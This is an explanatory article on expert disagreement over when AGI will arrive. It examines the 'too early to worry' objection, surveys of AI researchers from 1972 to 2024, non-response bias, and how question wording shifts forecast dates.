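# Expert disagreement about when AGI will arrive, and the case for preparing early

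## What was the "too early to worry" objection, and how was expert disagreement used against it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do. By contrast, narrow AI, such as the chess programs, translation systems and image classifiers of the 2010s, handles one kind of task. The National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that coordinates federal science policy, gave a typical definition of AGI in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016): a hypothetical future system "at least as advanced as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks".

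In the mid-2010s, several well-known people, including the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, warned that AGI could escape human control. A small number of researchers and philosophers called for safety work to begin long before anyone could build it. Many AI practitioners replied that AGI was so distant that the worry, or at least the work, was premature. Advocates of early work answered that experts disagreed about the arrival date by decades, and sometimes by centuries.

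### Timelines as probabilities over years

People in the field call a forecast of AGI's arrival a timeline. A full timeline is a probability distribution that gives, for every year *t*, the chance *F(t)* that AGI exists by the end of that year. *F* never falls over time, and it need not reach 100%, because a forecaster may think AGI might never arrive. In conversation, people often give a timeline as a single year, which leaves out most of the forecast.

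Surveys usually ask for a few points on this curve. The 10% date is the year by which the forecaster sees a 10% chance that AGI has arrived, and the 50% and 90% dates work the same way. Suppose a researcher in 2015 names 2025, 2045 and 2115. She gives a 10% chance to the first ten years, 40% to the next twenty, 40% to the following seventy, and the last 10% to "later or never". If a journalist wants one number, she will probably say 2045, and readers will think AGI is thirty years away without learning that she sees a 10% chance of it arriving within a decade.

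Real forecasts have this shape too. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord discusses the current distribution of Daniel Kokotajlo, who is widely seen as expecting AGI very soon. Kokotajlo is forecasting when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year is 2028, yet he gives only a 27% chance that it will have happened by then. His 50% date is 2030, and his 80% interval, the span between his 10% and 90% dates, runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord thinks a sensible policymaker who heard all this would conclude that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen, and that this would be a better summary than "four years".

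The threshold for AGI is also vague. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside that is easy to see from the valley but has no sharp edge for a climber walking into it. He considers it debatable whether AI in 2026 has already entered the cloud. The vagueness mattered less in 2015, when hardly anyone thought AI had done so.

### The objection in 2015 and 2016

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people's timelines for AGI tended to match their attitudes to safety work, an observation Ord takes from the AI policy researcher Helen Toner. People with "short" timelines expected AGI in something like ten to twenty years and thought preparation should start at once because it could take a long time. People with "long" timelines expected no sign of AGI in the next thirty years, and perhaps not this century, and they considered any work on controlling advanced AI premature, which is the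 "too early" objection.

The best-known wording of the "too early to worry" objection comes from Andrew Ng, who taught AI at Stanford and built AI systems at Google before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. The earliest version is in an interview with the news site Fusion, now online as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. The interview dates from February 2015 at the latest, according to a notice on a robotics site, Robohub's *The case against killer robots* (2015). Ng said he did not work on "preventing AI from turning evil" for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. A Mars colony might be crowded and polluted some centuries from now, and somebody would have to deal with that, but he thought working on it today would not be productive. He said AI that turns evil might come in hundreds or thousands of years, and was "just so far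 away that I don't know how to productively work on that".

Most people know the remark in a shorter form. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, quoted Ng at a San Francisco conference on 9 March 2016: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." This version leaves out the point about productive work and keeps only the point that the problem is far off.

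The Fusion interviewer also asked Ng whether he foresaw sentient AI in forty years. Ng replied that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". He cited English-to-Chinese translation systems, which had been trained on nearly all existing parallel text and still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. The interviewer fairly remarked that this did not answer the question. Ng had given a reason to think that AGI required ideas nobody yet had, but he had not estimated how long they would take. He also switched between "evil", "sentient" and "human-level" AI, which are different things. A machine could match people at every kind of work without being sentient or malicious, and the surveys of researchers were about ability to do the work.

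Two official documents of autumn 2016 gave the objection a more careful form. The first was *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a long-running Stanford project that convenes a panel every few years to assess the state of AI. Its seventeen writers included the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Oren Etzioni, who published his own survey on the subject that year. The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It wrote that nobody had developed machines with long-term goals and intentions of their own, and that nobody was likely to in the near future. The overview goes much further, describing a race of superhuman robots as neither "on the horizon or probably even possible".

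These statements differ in strength, but readers treated them as equivalent. The panel was asked to consider life in a typical North American city up to 2030, so "imminent" and "near future" cover about fifteen years. Only "probably even possible" applies to later years, and the panel asserts it in its opening pages without an argument. Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks to humanity's survival, singled out this sentence when a reporter asked him about the panel's work. In the article, which the website gotcha! reposted, he calls the claim controversial and says that some AI researchers find it too pessimistic.

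The White House document followed on 12 October 2016. In the covering letter, John Holdren and Megan Smith, President Obama's science adviser and chief technology officer, called it "very unlikely" that machines would show broad intelligence comparable to or exceeding that of humans within twenty years. In the main text, the National Science and Technology Council said it shared the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI would "not be achieved for at least decades". It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy".

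In a footnote to the sentence about consensus, the council put the range of expert opinion at anywhere from 2030, then fourteen years away, to centuries, which fits poorly with a consensus. It discounted the early end because AI forecasters had a long history of excessive optimism. In 1957, for example, Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would outplay humans at chess within ten years, and it took forty. Sixteen pages later the council cited a survey in which half the respondents saw at least an even chance of human-level AI by 2040. That is hard to reconcile with the view that AGI is very unlikely by 2036. The council did not endorse both, since it called the survey's predictions highly uncertain, but its report recorded the disagreement that advocates of early work relied on.

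### Three claims inside the objection

"It is too early to worry about AGI" can mean at least three things, and the people who said it seldom separated them.

The objection assumes that AGI is certainly far off. Many supporters of early safety work would agree that it is probably far off, which is a much weaker claim. Ng did not say "certainly", but his analogy works only if AGI is almost certainly far off. Nobody thinks there is a 10% chance that Mars will be overcrowded in fifteen years, and if somebody did, the analogy would be less persuasive. Holdren and Smith's "very unlikely" leaves more room for AGI to arrive early, but without a number we can't tell how much.

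Ng inferred from AGI's distance that **nothing useful can be done yet**, but distance alone does not determine whether safety research is useful now. Some groundwork could be useful today even if AGI is a century away, while research could be futile with AGI only fifteen years away if everything depends on the details of a design that nobody has thought of. The National Science and Technology Council was sceptical about dates but did not accept this part of the objection. It recommended "investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how their challenges might be managed", alongside work on the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had worked on the long-term problem for years, called the result "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

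**Other problems deserve the effort more.** Ng and the Stanford panel thought it too early for one long-range worry about AI but time to address another, its effect on jobs and incomes. At a 2015 conference, Ng named widespread unemployment as the worst case for AI, according to InformationWeek's *Artificial Intelligence Will Put Us Out Of Work* (2015), and he told Fusion that machines might displace workers much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm labourers. The Stanford panel judged it "not too soon" for a public debate on how to share the economic gains from AI, and its chair, Peter Stone, listed jobs and incomes among the matters that "we should begin addressing now", according to Stanford News' *Stanford-hosted study examines how AI might affect urban life in 2030*.

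The panel also warned that if society met AI mainly with fear and suspicion, the resulting missteps would slow the technology or drive it underground, and would hinder work on safety and reliability. On this view, premature worry does harm as well as wasting effort.

The National Science and Technology Council made a subtler version of the objection. It argued that the government's near- and medium-term policies should be almost exactly the same whether or not fears about superintelligence were justified, because the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to tackle the milder risks already visible and fund some longer-term research. Someone who accepts this argument has little need to estimate when AGI will arrive, because the estimate would barely change those policies.

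### The reply from disagreement

Advocates of preparing early began their reply by pointing out that people who had studied the question gave very different answers. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports "great variation among the respondents" in a 2016 survey of authors from a leading machine-learning conference. Many individual forecasts in that decade's surveys put the chance of AGI arriving within the next ten or twenty years at around 10%.

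The reply is that the people best placed to know when AGI will arrive disagree widely, and many of them do not rule out its arrival within one or two decades. Someone with no better evidence than theirs cannot justifiably be confident that it is far off. So nobody can dismiss concern about AGI as premature merely by saying that AGI is a long way away.

Disagreement among informed people bears directly on the claim that AGI is certainly far off, because it is evidence about how confident one may be. An answer to the claim that nothing useful can be done yet also has to show that some worthwhile work is possible before the design of AGI is known, and perhaps that this work has a long lead time, meaning it takes years to be ready for use. Answering the claim that other problems deserve the effort more requires some account of the size of the stakes, the number of people already at work, and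 what an extra researcher or dollar would achieve elsewhere. A survey of arrival dates doesn't provide any of this. Ng could have accepted every point about dates and still preferred to work on unemployment.

The philosophers Müller and Bostrom polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they concluded that the experts thought superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in virtually every field) likely within a few decades and quite possibly bad for humanity, and that this was reason enough to study its impact "before it is too late". This early argument for action depends on the experts' central estimate being roughly right and on a further premise about harm, whereas the reply from disagreement relies on the spread of their answers and requires no view about which is correct. Müller and Bostrom also offered a fallback argument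 that is closer to that reply. They knew of no compelling reason to think that progress in AI would halt or that superintelligent systems would be good for humanity.

The reply is compatible with thinking AGI is far off, though critics often heard it as a prediction that AGI was near. Someone whose 50% date is 2080 can accept every step if she gives the next two decades some real probability and admits that well-informed colleagues give them more. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who had just founded a centre for research on AI that stays under human control, told the reporter who had also spoken to Tegmark that he agreed with the Stanford panel that AI was no imminent threat. He still questioned the panel's outlook. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the basis of an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures, likewise opens by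 arguing from the size of the possible benefits and pitfalls, without appealing to an early date.

The same expert disagreement that should keep an onlooker from being sure that AGI is distant should also keep them from being sure that it is close, since the range that the White House council reported ran to centuries.

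## What did the surveys of the 2010s ask, and what did researchers answer?

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counts at least nineteen surveys, conducted between 1972 and 2022, that asked researchers when AI would reach something like human level. In every survey, the combined forecast was later than 2030. Most of these forecasts were between 2035 and 2050, but those from surveys since 2016 were mostly between 2040 and 2070. The surveys polled very different groups of people and used very different tests for human-level AI.

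### Polls before 2012

In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near the field how many years they expected to pass before "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". Müller and Bostrom reproduce five points from his graph. Nobody answered five years, 1% answered ten, 17% twenty, 19% fifty and 25% more than fifty. Nearly a fifth of the sample therefore expected adult-level machines by 1992. The five figures add up to only 62%, so more than a third of the sample is unaccounted for.

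The audience was more pessimistic at AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College attended by the surviving participants of the 1956 workshop there, along with graduate students and a few theoreticians. 123 people voted on when machines would first be able to simulate learning "and every other aspect of human intelligence". Fifty chose "more than 50 years", another fifty chose "never", and twenty-three expected it within fifty years.

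Two small polls covered people with a special interest in AGI. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel questioned twenty-one participants of a 2009 AGI conference, on paper and without anonymity. The 50% dates were 2030 for a machine that could pass a third-grade school exam, 2040 for one that could pass the Turing test (convincing a judge in conversation that it is human) and 2045 for one that could do research worthy of a Nobel prize. In January 2011, thirty-five participants of a conference on machine intelligence, 41% of those present, filled in a poll that Sandberg and Bostrom describe as informal in *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011). Their median 10%, 50% and 90% dates for human-level machine intelligence were 2028, 2050 and 2150, according to *When will we get our robot overlords?* (2011), which announced the results.

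People who attend AGI conferences probably think AGI more feasible than most AI researchers do. AI Impacts, a research project that collects forecasts of advanced AI, warns that several of the surveyed groups probably over-represent people who are especially optimistic about its early arrival. Its *AI Timeline Surveys* reports that in 2005, 26 technology experts with no connection to AGI conferences gave a median date of 2085 for AI that could functionally replicate a human brain.

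### Four groups of experts, 2012–13

Müller and Bostrom tried to reach beyond this circle. They also coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), because they thought that established terms such as "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" would associate the questionnaire with particular camps. They defined HLMI as a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They later regretted leaving "most" vague, since it could mean most kinds of profession or the professions that most working people do.

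They invited 549 people in four groups and received 170 replies, a rate of 31%:

- participants of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, who mostly did no technical work and often doubted claims of easy progress (43 of 88 replied);
- participants of two conferences on AGI held in Oxford in December 2012, most of whom did technical work (72 of 111);
- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, all published researchers (26 of about 250);
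- the hundred most-cited living authors in AI (29 of 100).

Müller and Bostrom counted people who belonged to more than one group once for each group, so slightly fewer than 170 people may have replied. About two-thirds of the replies came from the two conference groups, whose meetings Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted.

Before asking about dates, the questionnaire asked respondents to tick, from a list, the research approaches that might contribute most to HLMI, partly to make them think about what the goal involved. Cognitive science was the most common choice, at 48%, while 40% ticked artificial neural networks, the approach behind most of the progress since. A third ticked methods "currently completely unknown", which fits Andrew Ng's view that human-level AI needed ideas nobody yet had. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant link between the approaches people favoured and the dates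 they gave.

Respondents then chose the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that HLMI would exist, assuming that science continued without major disruption. They could pick any year from 2012 to 5000, or "never". The median answers were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. Half of the respondents therefore gave HLMI at least a 10% chance of arriving within about ten years.

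The 10% dates hardly differed between groups, with medians from 2020 to 2024, but the 50% dates differed more. The AGI conference participants, the largest group, gave 2040, the philosophy conference participants 2048, and both the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors 2050. The often-quoted date of 2040 therefore matches the median of the group most committed to AGI, and Müller and Bostrom's summary uses the range 2040–2050. Some second-hand accounts obscure the differences between groups. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* lists 2022, 2040 and 2075 for the most-cited authors, but those are the figures for all groups combined. The paper gives 2024, 2050 and 2070 for the most-cited authors, so the error makes their 50% date a decade too early.

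The medians don't show how far apart the individual answers were. The mean 50% date was 2081, forty-one years after the median, with a standard deviation of 153 years. Respondents couldn't choose a year in the past, but the menu extended three thousand years into the future, and a few chose very late dates. Those answers pull the mean far from the typical answer and make the standard deviation a poor guide to where most people stood, although it does show that the late tail was very long.

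Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of these averages. Two people ticked "never" for the 10% date, seven for the 50% date and twenty-eight, or 16.5%, for the 90% date. Someone in the last group may still think HLMI is possible, and may even give it an even chance by 2060, but doubt that their confidence should ever reach 90%. Treating "never" as later than any year would push the median 90% date back somewhat and barely move the median 50% date. Some respondents seem to have answered carelessly, because about thirty ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim" in the question about approaches, yet only seven ticked "never" for the 50% date.

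### Machine-learning authors, 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of machine-learning researchers, whose methods were then driving the field. In May and June 2016, the team wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at the previous year's two leading machine-learning conferences, NIPS (since renamed NeurIPS) and ICML, and 352 (21%) replied. Most worked in universities, and the median respondent was six years into a career, so this was a much younger group than the hundred most-cited authors Müller and Bostrom surveyed.

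Grace and colleagues also used the term HLMI but defined it more strictly, as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Under the full wording, given in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), respondents were to ignore aspects of tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted as a jury member, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. A machine that matched a typical worker in most professions would have met Müller and Bostrom's definition but fallen far short of this one.

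Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves with equal weight to get their headline result. This put the chance of HLMI at 10% within nine years, by 2025, and 50% within forty-five, by 2061. Respondents who named years, as Müller and Bostrom's had, gave medians of 15, 40 and 100 years. Those who instead gave probabilities for set years implied later dates, and a separate group asked about automating every occupation put the 50% date 122 years away.

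The 2016 survey used a stricter definition, which should produce later dates. AI Impacts puts its 50% date on the most comparable question at 2057, compared with 2040 in the earlier poll. But the two surveys also reached different people, so the seventeen-year difference doesn't show that experts became more pessimistic between 2013 and 2016.

The respondents seem not to have known how much they disagreed. AI Impacts reports that more than half chose "not much" when asked how far their views on the date of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's.

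### Later surveys, 2017 to 2019

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher mainly interested in job automation, included one question on HLMI in a 2017 survey. According to Grace and colleagues, its wording was almost identical to that of the 2016 survey question. Walsh received replies from 200 authors at general AI conferences and 101 robotics experts, whose median dates for a 50% chance of HLMI were 2061 and 2065, respectively. He also asked 548 online readers of an article about a poker-playing program. These non-experts gave 2039, more than twenty years earlier than either expert group. Walsh's result is useful mainly as a check on the 2016 survey, which covered only machine learning researchers. Researchers elsewhere in AI and robotics gave similar median dates.

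Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked what share of "human tasks" AI could perform at least as well as a typical human, and avoided every term for human-level AI. They defined human tasks as all the tasks people are currently paid to do. They approached randomly selected attendees at three conferences in the summer of 2018, collected 406 email addresses and received 164 complete replies, a rate of 40%. The median respondent thought AI could already do 21.5% of human tasks and expected it to do 60% within ten years.

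Respondents gave much later dates when the question required AI to do a larger share of human tasks. The median respondent saw an even chance that AI systems taken together could do half of all human tasks within 10 years, 90% within 25 years and 99% within 50. For a single broadly capable system, the medians were about 33 years for 90% of tasks and 50 years for 99%. Much of the forecast wait is for the last tenth of tasks, so the same respondent can give dates decades apart for AI that can do most human tasks and AI that can do all of them.

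In late 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed NeurIPS and ICML authors again, contacting 2,652 of them. They asked when machines would collectively be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2060. When they re-analysed the 2016 answers with their own pooling method, they got 2058, so the central forecast had barely moved in three years, even though the new definition was easier to meet.

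Zhang and colleagues also tested for change more directly by writing again to the 352 respondents of 2016, using the original definition. Eighty-four replied, and the researchers could compare the new answers of 49 with their earlier ones. The group's 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, and its 10% date from 2037 to 2042. With so few people, a shift of that size could easily be chance.

In the table below, the rows for 2016 and 2019 give pooled forecasts, and the other rows give medians of individual answers. Respondents in 2016 and 2018 answered in years from the time of the survey, and the table shows their answers converted to calendar dates.

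| Survey | Data from | People asked | Replies | Threshold | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2011 | Participants of a conference on machine intelligence | 35 (41%) | Human-level machine intelligence | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Two conference groups, Greek AI researchers, most-cited authors | 170 of 549 (31%) | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
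| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | Authors at NIPS and ICML | 352 of 1,634 (21%) | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2025 | 2061 | – |
| Walsh | 2017 | AI authors; robotics experts | 200; 101 | Almost the same as in 2016 | – | 2061; 2065 | – |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | Attendees of ICML, IJCAI and HLAI | 164 of 406 (40%) | One system, 90% of paid tasks | 2033 | 2050 | 2078 |
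| | | | | One system, 99% of paid tasks | 2048 | 2068 | 2118 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 524 of 2,652 (20%), 296 used | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2034 | 2060 | 2107 |

The reply to the "too early" objection relies mostly on the 10% dates. They fall between nine and seventeen years after the survey in every row except the strictest 2018 threshold, where the median respondent put the 10% date thirty years off. The claim that experts saw about a 10% chance of human-level AI within one or two decades is therefore a fair summary of most of these surveys, but it doesn't hold for every definition.

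### Which researchers expected it sooner

Grace and colleagues found in 2016 that neither a respondent's citation count nor the time since they started a doctorate predicted the date they gave. The researchers therefore found no agreement among the best-informed respondents that would have let an onlooker ignore the rest.

Forecasts varied with where respondents had studied. The pooled 50% date was 30 years away for respondents with a first degree from an Asian university and 74 years away for those who had studied in North America. The gap was slightly wider between the two countries with the most respondents, China (28 years) and the United States (76 years). The difference remained after Grace and colleagues controlled for gender, citations, seniority and question wording. Their regression implies that respondents educated in North America expected to wait almost three times as long as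 those educated in Asia, and respondents educated in Europe about 1.7 times as long.

The gap was much smaller for events that respondents thought were close. The two groups differed by less than six months on when AI could drive a truck, by about ten years on when it could replace a surgeon, and by sixty-four years on when all work could be automated. Grace and colleagues offer no explanation. Many of the people they count as Asian were studying or working on other continents by 2016, so the figures compare respondents by where they were educated and don't measure opinion in Asian laboratories.

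Later surveys only weakly support the gap found in 2016. Zhang and colleagues report that respondents who had studied in Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than those who had studied in North America, although the coefficient in their regression table implies a figure nearer 38%. They also ask anyone who cites the result to add that it is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, a stricter standard used when testing many predictors at once. Gruetzemacher and colleagues sorted respondents by where they lived. Their estimates for residents of Asia were somewhat later than those for residents of North America at all five thresholds, the reverse of the 2016 pattern, but with only about 160 respondents this is weak evidence. The 2016 gap existed among that year's respondents but may not be a lasting feature of the field.

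The choice of conference had a clearer effect in 2018. One of the three meetings, HLAI, was devoted to human-level AI and included that year's AGI conference. Its attendees expected to wait about half as long as the other respondents for a single system able to do 99% of human tasks, and they were more certain of their dates. Recruiting at such a meeting produces shorter forecasts, as AI Impacts suspected had happened in the early polls.

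Selection can distort some answers much more than others. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, the AGI conference group and the most-cited authors were ten years apart on the 50% date but only two on the 10% date. They disagreed far more about harm. The AGI group gave an average probability of 24% that the long-run effect of HLMI would be "extremely bad", meaning an existential catastrophe, while the most-cited authors gave 8%. The overall figure of 18% therefore depends heavily on people who had chosen to attend meetings about AGI.

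### The people who did not answer

Most of the people contacted never replied. Müller and Bostrom wrote to the hundred most-cited authors that the questionnaire would reflect researchers' actual views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion", but 29 of the hundred responded.

Researchers who find the whole subject misguided have a reason not to answer surveys about it. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, was invited to respond because he had given a keynote lecture at the 2011 philosophy conference. He refused: "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." He considered talk of imminent superintelligence misguided and the questionnaire a waste of time. If many others declined for his reasons, the published dates are too early.

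Müller and Bostrom tested whether non-respondents held different views from respondents. They picked twenty-eight non-respondents at random, eleven from the philosophy conference and seventeen from the most-cited authors, and pressed them by personal email to take part. Three did so. The one from the philosophy conference put the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 55 years later than that group's median, while the two most-cited authors put it 25 years earlier than theirs. Müller and Bostrom concluded that they had found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but acknowledged that the sample was too small for a confident judgment. It is too small for almost any judgment, since twenty-five of the twenty-eight still did not respond, and people with Dreyfus's view of the survey are the least likely to answer a reminder.

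Grace and colleagues took precautions against a biased sample. They paid respondents, kept the questionnaire to about twelve minutes and did not mention its subject in the invitation, so nobody could decline the invitation because they thought AGI was nonsense. They later compared public information on 406 respondents and a random sample of 399 people who had not replied. They describe the differences as small, though some were not trivial. Non-respondents had about 65% more citations on average (4,528 against 2,741) and two and a half more years in the field, and 10% were women, against 5% of respondents. The shares educated in Asia and in North America were similar.

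The survey under-represented senior and highly cited researchers, but this probably had little effect on the results, because seniority and citations had no detectable relation to the dates respondents predicted. Region was strongly related to the predicted date, but the two groups in this comparison nearly matched on region. They may still have differed in whether they found long-range forecasting worthwhile, which public profiles don't record. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out bias from variables they did not measure.

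In the 2019 survey, 214 of the 524 respondents left the forecasting questions blank, and Zhang and colleagues excluded a few more for unusable answers. The HLMI forecast is therefore based on about 11% of the people they contacted. Some of the blanks may be unrelated to respondents' views on HLMI, since the questionnaire also covered ethics and immigration, and a technical fault removed questions from some copies. Respondents were again less cited than non-respondents, but this comparison does not show whether those who skipped the forecasts held different views from those who made them.

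About 85 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents gave HLMI at least a 10% chance by 2022. If all 379 non-respondents would have disagreed, those 85 still make up 15% of everyone invited. If all of them would have agreed, the share rises to about 85%. The follow-up doesn't narrow this range much, so the poll cannot establish what most of the invited experts believed, and anyone arguing from the respondents' central estimate has to assume that the non-respondents held similar views. The reply from disagreement requires only that a sizeable minority of informed people take early arrival seriously, and that minority exists whatever the non-respondents believed. It isn't confined to AGI enthusiasts. About fifteen of the hundred most-cited authors gave at least a 10% chance by 2024, even though seventy-one of the hundred didn't respond.

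## Why did the dates change so much with the wording of the question?

In their 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, Grace and colleagues randomly gave respondents different versions of the question about human-level AI. Random assignment gives each group a similar mix of views, so a large difference between the groups' answers almost certainly comes from the questions. In the most extreme case, the median estimate for the chance of arrival within twenty years was a thousand times higher under one version than under another.

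### Asking for a year or for a probability

Half of the respondents who forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) answered fixed-probability questions, which asked how many years it would be until there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that HLMI existed. The other half answered fixed-year questions, which asked for the chance that it would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. According to AI Impacts, the 40 was a typing error for 50, which the other fixed-year questions used. The error makes the two groups easier to compare, because the median respondent to the fixed-probability questions put a 50% chance of HLMI exactly 40 years away. In the fixed-year group, the median chance of HLMI within 40 years was 30%.

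Both questions are about the same curve, which gives the chance that HLMI exists within any given number of years. A fixed-probability question gives people a probability and asks for the number of years, and a fixed-year question does the reverse. Anyone whose 50% date is at most 40 years away must put the chance of HLMI within 40 years at 50% or more, and anyone with a later date must put it below 50%. About half of the people who named years named 40 or fewer, so about half of the people who gave probabilities should have answered 50% or more, and their median should have been close to 50%.

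The 2016 questionnaire also included questions, in both wordings, about when machines could take over particular occupations. The published medians allow nine exact comparisons, and in eight of them respondents gave a lower chance when the question fixed the year. The exception is truck driving, which respondents gave a 50% chance of automation within ten years under both wordings. The table shows one comparison for each of six events.

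| Event | Median fixed-probability answer | Median chance when asked about the same period |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 90% within 20 years | 75% |
| Retail salesperson | 90% within 20 years | 60% |
| Surgeon | 90% within 50 years | 50% |
| AI researcher | 50% within 50 years | 10% |
| HLMI | 50% within 40 years | 30% |
| All occupations | 10% within 50 years | 3% |

The vagueness of "human-level" AI can't be the whole cause, since the wording also affected answers about retail salespeople, whose job everybody understands. AI Impacts had also seen the effect in earlier trials with paid online workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports it again in the 2023 round of the survey. The 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away in fixed-probability answers and 34 years away in fixed-year answers.

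The difference may be partly because a fixed-probability question assumes that the chance will reach 90% some day, whereas a fixed-year question lets a doubter answer 0%. But this can hardly matter for truck driving, which the median respondent thought 95% likely to be automatable within fifty years. In their 2017 paper, Grace and colleagues note that earlier research on forecasting had found similar differences but gave no clear guidance on which wording produces more accurate forecasts. They therefore averaged the two groups' answers to get their headline date for HLMI, 45 years away.

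### Asking about tasks or about occupations

A separate group of respondents forecast the "full automation of labor", which Grace and colleagues defined as the point when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The pooled forecast gave a 50% chance of this within 122 years, compared with 45 years for HLMI. The median estimate of the chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation.

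These answers are in the wrong order. HLMI requires machines to do *every* task better and more cheaply than people. Every occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that met this standard could also do every occupation. HLMI therefore can't arrive before full automation becomes possible, though it could arrive later, because some tasks belong to no paid occupation. In any given year, the chance that full automation has become possible should be at least as high as the chance that HLMI exists, but the pooled forecasts put it lower. In the 2016 medians, HLMI even came ten years before the automation of a single occupation, AI researcher.

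Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent contradicted herself on record. Someone asked both might have noticed the conflict and changed an answer. But since the groups were random, a typical respondent would probably have given the early date or the late one depending on which question she received.

In their 2024 paper, Grace and colleagues are more cautious about the logic and call the relationship between tasks and occupations "debatable". "Every task" would naturally include deciding what to do next and keeping a project on course for months, because workers do these things. They are therefore a weak reason to argue that a job is more than its separate tasks, and it would be strange if automating them took another seventy-seven years.

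The gap has appeared in every round of the survey. The 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the full-automation dates for the first three rounds. Its 2016 date is two years earlier than the original figure of 122 years implies. AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The figures for that round are as reported by the Hungarian news site Portfolio.hu.

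| Survey fielded | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The answers aren't random noise. The HLMI date moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, even with a new set of respondents, while replacing "tasks" with "occupations" moved it by decades in both surveys.

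Grace and colleagues also estimated a date indirectly. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own research area had covered since they entered it, then extended that rate into the future. AI Impacts took the method from the economist Robin Hanson, who had found that it gave much later dates than direct questions. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023 it gave a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years of the pooled HLMI forecast and far from the 93 years for full automation. This gives the earlier date only a little support, because human-level performance in one research area is less demanding than superiority at every task, and the projection assumes that progress continues at the same average rate.

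### Possible explanations

Grace and colleagues write that they "do not know what accounts for this gap". Respondents were randomly assigned to the questions, so the questions caused the gap, but the ones about HLMI and full automation differ in several ways. Their 2024 paper lists four possible causes without testing any of them separately, though some other survey answers are relevant to them.

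Only the HLMI questions told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so someone who expected a war or a collapse to halt research could consistently give later dates for full automation. But this is very unlikely to explain the 2016 answers. If HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years assuming science continues, and full automation has a 0.01% chance without that assumption, then the chance that science continues can be no higher than 0.1%, because HLMI would bring full automation with it. Yet the median respondent to the occupation questions gave machines a 75% chance of being able to replace truck drivers within the same 20 years.

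Respondents don't seem to have been thinking mainly of physical work when they gave later dates for "occupations" than for "tasks". If they had been, physical jobs should have the late dates. In 2016, the median 50% dates for truck drivers and surgeons were 10 and 30 years away, both sooner than HLMI, whereas the date for AI researchers, who work mostly at a computer, was later than HLMI. The 2023 survey asked people to name an occupation likely to be among the last to become automatable. Grace and colleagues sorted the answers into job families, and the most common was computer and mathematical work, with 91 mentions, though AI researchers may overrate the difficulty of their own work.

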